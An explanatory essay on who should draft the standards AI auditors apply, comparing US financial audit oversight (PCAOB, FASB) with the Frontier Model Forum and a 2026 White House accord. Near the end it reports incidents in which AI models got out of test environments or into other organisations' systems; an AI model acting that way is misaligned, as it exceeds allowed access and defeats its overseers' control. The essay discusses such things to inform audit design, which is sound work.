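# Who should write the standards that AI auditors audit against

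## What an AI auditor measures against, and why the author of the standard matters

In an AI audit, an auditor compares an AI system, or the company that builds it, with a set of written requirements and reports whether it meets them. The auditor may work for the company itself, for one of its customers, or for neither. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), a handbook from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), calls these first-, second- and third-party audits, respectively. Public debate is mostly about third-party audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes these audits as verifying what a developer claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices "against relevant standards".

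Passing an audit means only that the company met the standard the auditor used, so the body that drafts and adopts the standard (the standard-setter) largely decides what a pass is worth. For AI, much of that drafting has yet to be done. NTIA's *Role of Standards* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, called the "dearth" of agreed technical standards for evaluating AI systems a barrier to checking them. The gap remained in 2026, when *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, a review of published audits of whole AI systems, found that over half of the documents specified no explicit role for an auditor and that criteria varied widely between them. The question of who should write the standards has become urgent since December 2026, when the White House announced that six companies had agreed, under a voluntary accord, to hire outside auditors by the end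 of the month. It has also prompted calls for a new board to do the drafting.

### Three kinds of rule

People use "audit standard" for at least three different things. Audit criteria are the requirements that the auditor compares the company or system with. Assurance standards govern how the auditor works, including what evidence to gather, how independent to be, and what to report. Accreditation rules determine which firms count as competent and impartial enough to audit. A different body can write each of these, and an auditor can follow an excellent assurance standard while applying criteria that require almost nothing.

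ISO lists laws, published standards and the audited organisation's own policies as possible audit criteria. *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* (Faveri, Auld and Renckens, 2024) points out that whoever drafts the criteria makes two choices. The first is what to audit, such as the training data, the testing procedure or the people who manage the system. The second is what result is good enough, for example whether a system should pass at 50%, 80% or 81%. Some criteria, such as management-system standards, don't involve the second choice. They require documented processes inside an organisation but set no level of performance for its products. A company can therefore hold a certificate for well-run AI governance and still deploy a hiring model that produces biased results, an example from *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026).

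The best-known assurance standard for this kind of work is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). It is the accounting profession's general standard for examining anything other than past financial information. It has no requirements specific to AI safeguards or sustainability reports, so it applies as readily to one as to the other. Before accepting a job, the auditor must establish that suitable criteria exist, that the report's users can see them, and that the necessary evidence can probably be obtained. The auditor then gathers evidence and writes a conclusion at one of two levels. For "reasonable assurance", the auditor does enough work to make a wrong conclusion acceptably unlikely, then gives a positive opinion. For "limited assurance", the auditor does less work and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests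 a material error.

ISAE 3000 gives auditors some power to reject weak criteria. The IAASB names five characteristics of suitable ones: relevance, completeness, reliability (different auditors would reach reasonably consistent results with them), neutrality and understandability. Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify, and an auditor who finds the criteria unsuitable must normally decline the work unless someone changes them. But the test depends partly on who wrote the criteria. If they come from law, or from a recognised body of experts with a transparent procedure, the auditor may presume them suitable unless there are signs to the contrary. That presumption does not cover criteria that a trade group drew up privately or that a firm sells as its own product. The IAASB also advises auditors to consider who selected the criteria, since an engagement is more likely to have a rational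 purpose if the people relying on the report helped choose them.

Brown, who runs an AI audit firm, argues that the AI field should stop reinventing assurance standards and work on criteria instead. The evidence comes from the independent audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of very large online platforms. The European Commission modelled the audit method on the assurance standard ISAE 3000, and the accounting firms handled the procedure well. But they found hardly any criteria for judging how the platforms' algorithms behaved, so each firm wrote its own from the text of the law. Brown's praise for ISAE 3000 calls for some caution, because Brown's firm lobbied for its use and has an interest in its spread. The complaint about missing criteria is easier to accept, since NTIA, which sells no audits, made much the same one.

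Larrimer, writing for auditors, describes accreditation as "formal recognition that an organization is competent to perform specific tasks". The bodies that grant it must follow another international standard, ISO/IEC 17011. Their authority can come from a government, but *Accreditation Body*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also lists contracts, market acceptance and the owners of certification schemes as sources. If the authority comes from a scheme's owner, one organisation could both write the criteria and decide who may audit against them. Another danger is competition between programmes that train and credential AI auditors. Faveri and colleagues expect these programmes to multiply, and fear that they will compete by being cheaper and quicker.

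Other industries divide the work of auditing in various ways. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) splits an audit into three steps (developing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence) and compares who does each in nine high-risk fields. In American aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence on security, and the public body judges only the auditors. The study shows that different bodies can do different steps, but not who should do each, because it doesn't measure which arrangement works best.

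### One safeguard, three verdicts

An audit's result depends heavily on its criteria. In a hypothetical example, a company has built a safeguard to block requests for help with serious crimes. An auditor sends it 1,000 such requests. The safeguard blocks 970 and lets 30 through.

Suppose a safeguard blocked 970 of 1,000 requests, and the same auditor assesses it under three different criteria, with nobody cheating. If the criterion is that the company must have a documented process for testing its safeguards, the company passes once it produces the document and the auditor confirms that staff follow it. The number of requests blocked doesn't affect the result. If the company must meet its own published target of 95%, it passes again, with 97%. If every company must block at least 99%, it fails, because the safeguard blocked 20 fewer requests than the 990 required.

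Whether a safeguard meets the minimum also depends on the mix of requests in the test. Say that 700 of the 1,000 requests were crude and the safeguard blocked them all, while 300 were disguised and it blocked 270 of those, or 90%. Its overall rate was 97%. Now let the company choose a fresh set, with 900 crude requests and 100 disguised ones. At the same rates the safeguard blocks 990 and meets the 99% minimum without any improvement. A drafter who sets the threshold but lets the company choose the test therefore does little to constrain the company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define the metrics themselves, and want audit criteria protected against this kind of gaming.

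Assurance standards and accreditation also matter in this example, though neither can set the 99% minimum. If the 1,000 requests are a random sample of the requests the criterion covers, the true blocking rate is probably between about 96% and 98%, above the company's 95% target and below the 99% minimum. If the auditor had sent only 100 requests and seen 97 blocked, the range would be about 92% to 99%, and the auditor could not be confident that the company had met even its own target. An assurance standard should determine how large a sample is enough, and Brown lists this among the questions that ISAE 3000 does not yet cover for AI. Accreditation should establish whether a firm has staff who can draw the sample properly.

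The threshold for acceptable risk is partly a judgement about how much harm people should tolerate, which engineers have no special authority to make. NTIA observed that technical standard-setters hesitate to settle disputes over such judgements and may not be equipped to. Many of them publish ways of measuring a risk without saying how much of it is too much. Measurement methods stay useful longer than thresholds, but complying with these standards doesn't show the public that anyone has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A vague standard can even leave people worse off than no audit would. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software that analyses DNA evidence, warns that vague standards, and standards defined by the target of the audit, can lend credibility to an inadequate system.

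### Capture, technical lag and conflict of interest

A standard-setter is captured when it comes to serve a group that its standards affect, usually the audited companies, instead of the public. This can happen without bribery. Drafting takes months of meetings about technical details, and the people who attend are those with the most at stake and the most knowledge, who in AI are mainly the developers. Following the work is expensive for everyone else. NTIA calculated that buying the standards mentioned in its public consultation would cost more than $1,700, and found at least one draft that outsiders could not read without a membership or access through a national standards organisation.

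The classic account is the economist Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argues that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. A rule that is worth a fortune to a few firms may cost each member of the public too little to justify the effort of finding out about it, so only the firms organise. One of Stigler's examples is a technical standard. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a 7,000-pound load if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds to trucks serving only one.

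Stigler's wider evidence was weaker. Across the states, truck weight limits were looser where railway hauls were long and trucks threatened the railways less, which looks like railway influence. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, relay another explanation, that states with long hauls may have had fewer people and so less danger from heavy trucks. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue more generally that too many scholars see that an industry gained from a rule and conclude that it captured the regulator. They say a claim of capture should require three things: an account of the public interest that others could dispute, a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry, and evidence that the industry intended the shift and helped to cause it. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public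 would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regime, from weak capture, where regulation still does some good but less than it could.

By that test, a committee full of developers' employees is not proof of capture. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of the same book, accept that regulators of complex industries may have to rely on the industry's information, and that this may still serve the public better than a ban or no regulation. They also describe "cultural capture", in which officials absorb an industry's view of the world and sincerely believe they are serving the public. Cultural capture is hard to reconcile with a test that requires intent, and it seems a likely hazard in a field where few people outside the companies know the technology well. The strict test is suited to judging an existing body, but someone designing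 a new one has no record to examine and has to judge it by its incentives.

Technical lag is the time by which a standard trails the technology it covers. It arises because drafters must circulate a text, collect objections, revise it and vote, and each additional party with a say can add another round. According to NTIA, an international standard usually takes roughly three years to go from first proposal to publication. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. A standard can stay useful longer than that, since a good criterion can outlive many versions of a product. But a test written for a system that only answers questions will miss the risks of one that also sends emails and spends money. The easiest way to save time is to consult fewer people, but those still consulted are likely to be the developers.

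A conflict of interest is a financial or career stake that could bias a person who writes, applies or enforces a standard. The familiar case is an auditor paid by the company it audits. A strict auditor may lose clients to a lenient one, so it has a reason to read ambiguous criteria generously. Stein and colleagues, drawing on earlier research on auditing, report that private auditors fail to produce high-quality audits when they have conflicts of interest with the companies they audit. People who draft standards can have the same conflict if a developer employs them or if they hope one will. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, setting waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and looking for other ways to pay for audits. These measures would help with drafters too, although many people with such a stake do honest work.

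### What to ask of a standard-setter

Six questions help show how exposed a standard-setter is to these problems, starting with who appoints the drafters and who pays them. A public authority, a group of member companies and a private owner will each tend to choose different people, and drafters who depend on the audited companies for their next appointment or their salaries have reason to avoid offending them. A standard-setter that earns its income from certificates also has a financial reason to avoid writing a standard that most companies would fail, because it would sell fewer certificates.

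Who votes on a standard can matter more than who attends the meetings. Developers may advise without a vote, hold a majority, or work under a consensus rule that lets a determined minority block a threshold. The time from a standard's proposal to its adoption is a rough measure of how far it lags behind the technology and of how long outsiders had to read the draft and object.

A voluntary standard becomes binding when a law refers to it, or when a customer or an insurer requires it. Otherwise, a company that dislikes the 99% minimum can choose another standard, or none. NTIA concluded that separate legal requirements are needed to set norms and compel companies to follow them. Making a standard binding also makes its wording matter more and gives companies a stronger reason to influence it.

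Finally, it matters who can reopen the standard, how quickly they can revise it, and whether the same people vote on the changes. A threshold that made sense for one generation of models may be too low for the next, and if the standards body needs three years to change it, auditors will keep certifying against the old number in the meantime. But a body that can change the threshold in a week can also lower it before anyone outside notices.

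## Financial auditing in the United States: from the profession's own rules to an independent board

American financial auditing is the model people most often hold up for AI auditing. Companies that sell securities to the US public must publish accounts and have an independent accounting firm audit them. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024) includes a comment in which the accounting firm PwC recommended this system to AI policymakers as "the gold standard". PwC earns its money from the system, so its praise alone is weak evidence. The case matters because Congress took the job of writing audit standards away from the auditors and gave it to a board created for the purpose, which now has more than twenty years of results.

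### The end of self-regulation

Before 2002, the auditors' professional association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), wrote the auditing standards for public companies. Gary Gensler, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 2021 to 2025, called this "an inherent conflict" in the SEC's *Opening Statement on Auditing Standards and Rules*. Audit firms also inspected one another, and in a speech reported in CPA Practice Advisor's *Twenty Years After SOX Was Signed Into Law*, Gensler said those inspections missed serious failings in auditors' independence and work. Gensler was not a neutral source, because he had advised a sponsor of the law that ended both practices, but few people defended the old system after the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002.

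In December 2001 the energy company Enron went bankrupt, and the telephone company WorldCom followed in July 2002. Both had published false accounts, and Arthur Andersen had audited both. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that July, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation outside the government, to write auditing standards, inspect audit firms and punish violations.

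The AICPA became an adviser on standards for audits of public companies, though it still writes the standards for audits of private companies. Under the Act, the PCAOB may adopt standards that professional groups propose, but it can rewrite or repeal any part of them. By late 2003, the AICPA's standards committee was sending the PCAOB recommended amendments, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Institute Proposes Auditing Standards Changes to PCAOB* (2003). A year or two earlier, the committee could have adopted them itself.

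For public companies, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private non-profit, now decides what accounts must show, and the PCAOB decides how auditors check them. Suppose a company sells a three-year subscription for $300, paid in advance. FASB's standards determine how much of the $300 counts as revenue in the first year, while the PCAOB's determine what evidence the auditor needs that the customer exists and has paid. PCAOB inspectors may later check the auditor's file for this evidence.

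In the terms used for AI audits, FASB writes the audit criteria and the PCAOB writes the assurance standards. The PCAOB also does something close to accreditation, since a firm must register with it before auditing a public company. The SEC oversees both bodies. It has relied on FASB's standards since 1973, but NTIA notes that the SEC keeps the legal power to write accounting standards itself.

### What the safeguards were meant to prevent

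Congress put the PCAOB's main protections in the Act itself, now codified in the United States Code as *Public Company Accounting Reform and Corporate Responsibility* (2019). Exactly two of the board's five members must be, or have been, certified public accountants, which guarantees some expertise while denying the profession a majority. If one of the two is the chair, that person must have stopped practicing at least five years before joining the board.

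Board members work full-time, may not hold another job, and may not take money from an accounting firm apart from a fixed pension. The restrictions on working for a firm later are weaker. The Act requires a one-year ban on former members practising before the board and allows bans of up to a year for former staff, but it does not stop either from joining an audit firm the day after leaving.

The board's money comes mainly from a compulsory fee on public companies. Each company pays in proportion to its average market value. Brokers and dealers pay a separate share based on their capital. Audit firms pay only registration and annual fees that cover the cost of processing their paperwork. The firms therefore can't deprive the board of money by withholding contributions, and the board doesn't need Congress to fund it each year. Fines go towards scholarships for accounting students, so the board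 has no financial incentive to impose them. FASB receives a similar fee, so it doesn't have to depend on donations from the companies that use its standards.

The SEC approves the PCAOB's budget and appoints its members after consulting the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve. No new standard takes effect without the SEC's approval, so even if audit firms captured the board, they would still need to get a weak standard past a public authority. Approval also gives the standards legal force, because breaking a PCAOB rule violates federal securities law.

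All this gives the SEC a great deal of power, which Congress tried to limit. Board members serve five-year terms, which originally expired one at a time, and the Act says the SEC may remove them only for serious misconduct or failure to do the job, after a hearing. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the restriction on removal in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB*. It held that the SEC's commissioners, whom the President could not readily dismiss, could not supervise board members whom the commissioners could not readily dismiss. The SEC has since been able to remove PCAOB members at will.

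### Twenty-three years of interim standards

In April 2003, the PCAOB adopted the AICPA's 49 existing standards on an interim basis so that auditors would have rules to follow while the new board drafted its own. According to Gensler, 42 were still in use when he arrived at the SEC 18 years later.

That count understates the PCAOB's work, because the board had also issued important new standards on assessing risk and on auditing companies' internal controls. But some of the standards it had not yet replaced were very old. The standard on confirmation, the procedure by which an auditor asks a bank or customer to verify a balance directly, dated from 1991. The board replaced it in 2023, and Erica Williams, then the PCAOB's chair, acknowledged in *Chair Williams' Statement on Adoption of New Standard* that it had not been substantively updated before then. The standard on whether a company can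 stay in business for another year dates from 1989. It was still in force in late 2026, when the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* listed its revision among projects for which staff were still drawing up a plan. The staff were also still working on guidance about auditors' use of AI.

The AICPA had lost the job of writing public-company audit standards because it was too close to the industry, but in the meantime it had updated many of its private-company standards and was revising its rules faster than the PCAOB. This is awkward for supporters of independence. Congress had set no deadline for replacing the interim standards, and the PCAOB also had inspections to run. Bloomberg Tax's *Audit Leader Behind US Rule Revamp Defies Calls to Slow Down* (2024) reports that the board had historically relied on inspections and small fines.

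Williams took over in January 2022 and tried to catch up through eight projects covering more than 25 standards. By August 2024 the board had finished five projects, and the audit firms were complaining about the pace. Most of the interim standards were still unchanged.

The most ambitious of the new standards was QC 1000, which covers a firm's quality control: how it trains and supervises staff, decides which clients to accept, and finds and corrects its own mistakes. It is in effect a management-system standard for auditors. The board proposed it in 2022 and adopted it in May 2024. The SEC approved it that September by three votes to two (Bramwell 2024, *SEC Green-Lights New PCAOB Quality Control Standard*), and it was due to take effect in December 2025.

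In August 2025 the PCAOB postponed QC 1000 by a year, saying that some firms faced problems that might be "insurmountable" by the original date. The board relaxed several of the standard's requirements in September 2026, and the SEC approved the changes in November, according to *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (Bramwell, 2026). The standard is due to take effect on December 15, 2026, four years after the PCAOB proposed it. That is a year longer than NTIA's estimate for a typical international standard.

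### Pressure from the audit firms

The episode also shows how firms can influence a board on which they have no seat. *PCAOB to Consider Amendments to Quality Control Standard* (Lynn, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had pushed for the delay after hearing from audit firms. The SEC then received 15 letters about the postponement, which show the imbalance between firms and investors that Stigler's theory predicts. Going by the letters listed in the PCAOB's *Supplemental Request for Comment* (2026), twelve came from people and groups that the board classed with the firms, and all twelve supported the delay. Two came from investor groups, which generally accepted more time but warned against using it to weaken the standard.

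The main dispute was about an outside reviewer. As adopted in 2024, QC 1000 required every firm that audits more than 100 public companies to appoint at least one independent person to examine how the firm had judged its own quality control. The firms objected to the cost and said that qualified people were hard to find. The PCAOB removed the requirement despite opposition from members of its own Investor Advisory Group. They said the board had overestimated the cost by using the pay of directors at America's largest companies as a benchmark for a much narrower job. They also thought it had overlooked a growing danger, as private equity investors were buying into accounting firms.

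Ho's *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* reports that Demetrios Logothetis, the PCAOB's chairman since early 2026, objected to the rule because the firm would choose, pay and possibly dismiss the reviewer. The reviewer would therefore have a motive to stay on good terms with the firm. This is a real conflict of interest, but the objection applies equally to ordinary audits, in which the company pays the auditor. Logothetis accepted that independent control over the reviewer's appointment and pay could solve the problem, but thought it would be difficult to arrange in private firms. George Botic, another board member, would have considered keeping the rule for the five firms that audit more than 500 public companies each, and doubted that the cost mattered much to them. He still voted for the package, which passed unanimously.

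By Carpenter and Moss's test, the evidence that this was capture is incomplete. The policy moved towards the industry, which had lobbied for the move, but whether the public lost by it is debatable. One of the other deleted rules had required firms to design a quality-control system even if they did no audits under PCAOB standards, and its removal will matter to few investors. The board also turned down a larger request from most of the commenters, who wanted QC 1000 to match the international standard or move closer to it, and kept several stricter American requirements.

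The clearest case of misconduct involved inspections rather than the wording of the standards. In 2015 a member of the PCAOB's inspection staff left for KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, with confidential information about which of KPMG's audits the board planned to inspect. Over the next two years, KPMG obtained more lists from people at the PCAOB, one of whom was hoping for a job at the firm. Partners used the lists to have staff recheck the audit files before the inspectors arrived. An AI company would have a similar advantage if it learned in advance which 1,000 requests an auditor would send to test its safeguard.

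KPMG reported the leak in 2017. Federal prosecutors charged six people the following January, and in 2019 the firm paid the SEC $50 million to settle charges over the leak and over cheating by its staff on training exams. The Act's rules for board members would not have prevented the leak, because they did not cover the staff, who held the valuable secrets. The one-year limits on former employees restricted their dealings with the board but let them work for the firms it inspected. Still, KPMG's conduct suggests that the inspections put some pressure on the firm, since its partners took serious risks to improve its poor results.

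### Pressure from politicians

The staggered terms were supposed to keep any one administration from replacing the whole board, but successive administrations replaced all or most of the members twice between 2017 and 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair's Departure Opens Door to Oversight Reforms*. The first overhaul followed the KPMG leak. The new chair, William Duhnke, also replaced most of the division directors, so the PCAOB lost much of its experienced management. The SEC removed Duhnke in 2021 and put Williams in charge six months later. In July 2025 Atkins asked Williams to resign. Williams told Accounting Today, in *Erica Williams hopes to see PCAOB continue its work*, "I serve at the pleasure of the Commission". The SEC has been able to remove board members at will since the Supreme Court's decision. Of the five members who voted on QC 1000 in September 2026,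 only Botic had served under Williams.

In 2025 Congress came close to abolishing the PCAOB. A budget bill that passed the House of Representatives in May would have moved the board's work into the SEC and ended its fees. The SEC already chose the board's members and approved its rules and budget, so a separate corporation could look like duplication. But the standards would then have come from an agency that depends on Congress for its yearly budget and has many other responsibilities. In June the Senate's parliamentarian, who rules on procedure, advised that the provision did not qualify for the process that lets budget bills pass by a simple majority. The Senate therefore dropped the provision, but Congress could try again.

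The new leaders also dropped almost every pending project in May 2026, keeping only one on technology from the previous year's agenda, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026). In June, for the first time, the PCAOB (2026) asked the public to comment on its agenda and on how it sets standards. The consultation ran for about six weeks.

Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time* (2026) noted that the subjects reopened in the consultation included two that investor advocates had supported and audit firms had criticised: the auditor's duty to look for signs that a client is breaking the law, and a requirement for firms to publish figures about their staffing and performance. By November the board had returned the first to its list of active projects and made the second a subject for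 research. A consultation of this kind gives outsiders a useful chance to influence the agenda, although the board had cleared the agenda before asking them.

Fines in auditing cases fell by half in 2025, to $17.6 million, but were still above the average for 2020 to 2024, according to JD Supra's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. Describing all this as a political gift to the audit firms would therefore be too simple. The changes of leadership more obviously damage continuity. A major standard can take longer to write than a chair stays in office, and firms that dislike a draft have good reason to wait for the next election.

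### Whether audits got better

PCAOB inspectors publish the share of audits in which the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. In staff reports covering all the firms inspected, that share was 29% in 2020, 34% in 2021, 40% in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Rates varied widely between firms. In the 2023 results, eight of the ten mid-sized firms that the board inspects every year had rates of 40% or more, Bloomberg Tax reported, while the four largest firms did better.

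These alarming numbers are a poor measure of whether the system works. In a deficient audit, the auditor had too little basis for approving the company's accounts, but the accounts may still have been correct. Inspectors choose many of the audits because they look risky, so the deficiency rate for all audits is probably lower. The reported rate can also rise because auditors got worse or because inspectors got stricter. There are no comparable figures for the years before 2002, when the firms inspected one another.

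Academic research gives better evidence, because it can compare auditors who face inspection with auditors who don't. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those whose governments refused to let its inspectors in. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) found that after inspectors criticised auditors more heavily, those auditors became more willing to issue adverse opinions on the internal controls of clients whose accounts contained errors. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) used the fact that inspections began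 at different times for different auditors. Share prices reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once inspections of its auditor had begun, which suggests that investors found the numbers more believable.

None of these three studies is a controlled experiment. For example, countries that admitted foreign inspectors may have differed in other ways from those that refused. But the studies use different methods and their results agree, so the improvement is probably real.

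These studies, however, measure the effect of inspection. In the years they cover, auditors were still working largely under standards that the AICPA had written, so better drafting by an independent board can't explain much of the improvement. More plausibly, auditors followed the existing rules more carefully once someone outside the profession could inspect their files and penalise them. The lesson for designing an AI standard-setter is that an adequate standard with real inspection may do more good than an excellent one without it.

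### Where the comparison with AI is weak

The PCAOB inherited established ways of measuring and checking accounts, which proposals to copy the board for AI tend to overlook. Accounts have a common unit, money, and merchants have kept them by double entry, with each transaction recorded in two places, since at least the fifteenth century. If the two sides don't match, there is an error. An auditor who doubts a bank balance can ask the bank. Accounting does involve difficult judgements, such as what a patent is worth or whether a customer will ever pay, but many of them can later be checked against the cash received. There is no equivalent unit for the danger posed by an AI model. A safeguard's blocking rate can't serve as one because it changes with the mix of requests in the test, and the absence of a disaster so far may be due to luck rather than the model's safety.

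The PCAOB also does only half of the job, because it tells auditors how to check accounts against rules that FASB has already written. An AI board with the PCAOB's powers could require large samples and honest reporting and punish auditors who skipped steps, but it would have no more basis than anyone else for choosing between a 95% and a 99% threshold. One idea that NTIA collected from its consultation is a PCAOB-like body that would train auditors, assess their qualifications and settle conflicts of interest, but not write the criteria. Writing criteria, which is FASB's role in financial auditing, is the larger part of the work for AI.

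Delays in updating standards would also do more harm in AI auditing than in financial auditing. Financial auditors could keep using a 1989 standard on failing companies because companies still fail in much the same way, by running out of cash, but tests for AI models go out of date much sooner.

An AI standards board would also be harder to fund independently. Thousands of companies pay the PCAOB's fee, so none of them has much leverage over the board. The same formula applied to half a dozen frontier developers would make each of them a major funder of its own standard-setter. Compulsory payments would limit this leverage, but the board could still lose a large part of its budget if one developer merged or moved abroad.

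## Frontier developers writing their own standards: the Frontier Model Forum and the White House accord

Until 2002, American auditors wrote the standards for their own work. In AI, the companies under audit are writing the criteria, and they have even more to lose than auditors do. They do this jointly through a trade body, the Frontier Model Forum. Six companies also promised to set internal standards under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement they signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026.

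### A trade body with six members

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following May. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, to join, a company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It also needs a record of safety work and a willingness to contribute. The first condition rules out universities, consumer groups and audit firms. Outsiders can still advise, and outside biosafety experts attend one of the Forum's working groups.

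The Forum has 501(c)(6) status, the American tax category for business leagues. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* states that members' fees fund it and that members' representatives make up its operating board. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives its revenue as $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If the six members paid equal shares, each would have contributed about $500,000 in 2025. That is a trivial sum for companies of this size, but a member that left because it objected to a strict draft standard could reduce the Forum's budget by a sixth.

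Each Forum member has one seat on the board, and four of the six people listed in the annual report have job titles in policy or public affairs. People who deal with governments for a living have reason to consider how a standard will look to lawmakers as well as whether it works, though their titles are weak evidence of how much they know about AI. The Forum says it does not lobby, though it has commented on drafts from NIST, the US government's standards laboratory, and testified before a House subcommittee in June 2026.

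Because the audited companies founded, fund and govern the Frontier Model Forum, asking whether they have captured it is less useful than asking whether it has written anything they would find hard to meet.

### Twenty-three documents in under three years

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* list includes 18 issue briefs and five technical reports published between October 2023 and July 2026, or about one document every six weeks. Four of the technical reports appeared within four months in 2025, while the PCAOB's standard on quality control has taken four years to reach its effective date.

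The documents are quick to write partly because they require little of companies. Eight of the 18 briefs have "preliminary", "emerging" or "early" in their titles. The Forum describes its 2024 brief on security practices as a baseline understanding of how firms currently approach security. Such a survey can help a newcomer catch up, but most of the companies it describes would pass an audit based on it.

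The technical reports are more ambitious. They explain how to carry out a frontier AI framework, a document in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks, and 12 developers had done so by April 2025, when the Frontier Model Forum introduced the series. Each company writes its own framework, so an auditor who checks a developer against its framework is applying the developer's own criteria.

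The Forum came closest to a shared criterion in May 2025, with a brief on biosafety thresholds. The brief reports an emerging industry consensus on when a model's biological capabilities may call for more testing or stronger safeguards. Agreement on this is useful because a company could otherwise avoid adding safeguards by declaring its model harmless. The consensus does not cover how well the safeguards must work.

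Other Forum documents concern what outsiders may see and do. A brief from March 2025 sorts the results of biological safety tests into those to publish, share only with trusted experts, or keep private. There is good reason for secrecy here, since a detailed result could help someone misuse a model. But the tiers also affect what critics of the companies can find out, and they reflect the companies' own preliminary thinking. In August 2025 the Forum added a technical report on third-party assessments, so its members have also written guidance on how others should examine them.

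Under ISAE 3000, auditors may not presume that a trade group's private criteria are suitable. Before using a Forum report as criteria, an auditor would have to establish that it was neutral, and specific enough for two auditors using it to reach similar conclusions.

The Forum's documents have no legal force, but they could gain some indirectly. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to describe how they incorporate industry-consensus best practices into their frameworks. The Forum is an obvious source of such practices.

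The Forum also pays for some of the tests that future criteria might use. Its founding members and several philanthropies set up the $12 million AI Safety Fund in 2023, and the Forum took over its management in 2025, after the institute running the fund announced its own closure. One grantee, SecureBio, built a test of 322 questions on practical problems in virology research, which regulators and academics can now use. Such grants help a field that has few agreed tests, but they also mean that some of the people best placed to design strict tests seek money from an association of the companies that would have to pass them.

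There is little evidence on whether any of this has made the Forum's members safer. In 2026 three of them, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments or into other organisations' systems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four such cases at Anthropic alone. These incidents look bad because the Forum had been publishing security advice since 2024, but nobody outside the companies knows how closely they followed it or how many incidents there would have been without it.

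### What the companies promised the White House

The incidents influenced the accord, which includes a commitment that models will not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. The accord, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is one page of text and one page of signatures. Trump signed it with the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. All of these companies except Nvidia and xAI belong to the Forum. Amazon and Microsoft, which are also members, did not sign.

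The accord requires "four layers of controls and audits" (quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026) but gives no deadlines. On December 3, the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who used to run the SEC. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out these deadlines, and the table below matches them to the four layers. The December list of companies includes SpaceX in place of xAI, another Musk company, which was on the September list.

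| Layer | What the accord requires | What the companies agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Announce a roadmap by December 31, 2026; have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Make sure the controls work and the company fixes any problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
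| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls are "operating as intended" | Hire the auditor by December 31, 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other three layers and see that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The phrase "operating as intended" lets the company set the audit criteria, because the company decides what is intended. A safeguard that blocks 970 of 1,000 dangerous requests would pass at a developer with a 95% target and fail at one with a 99% target. Even if both auditors made no mistakes, a customer comparing the two reports would conclude that the first company was safer.

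In December, the White House said the companies would hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That sounds broader than checking whether controls work as the company intended. But an auditor cannot report that a model is unsafe without some definition of a safe model, and the commitments do not provide one.

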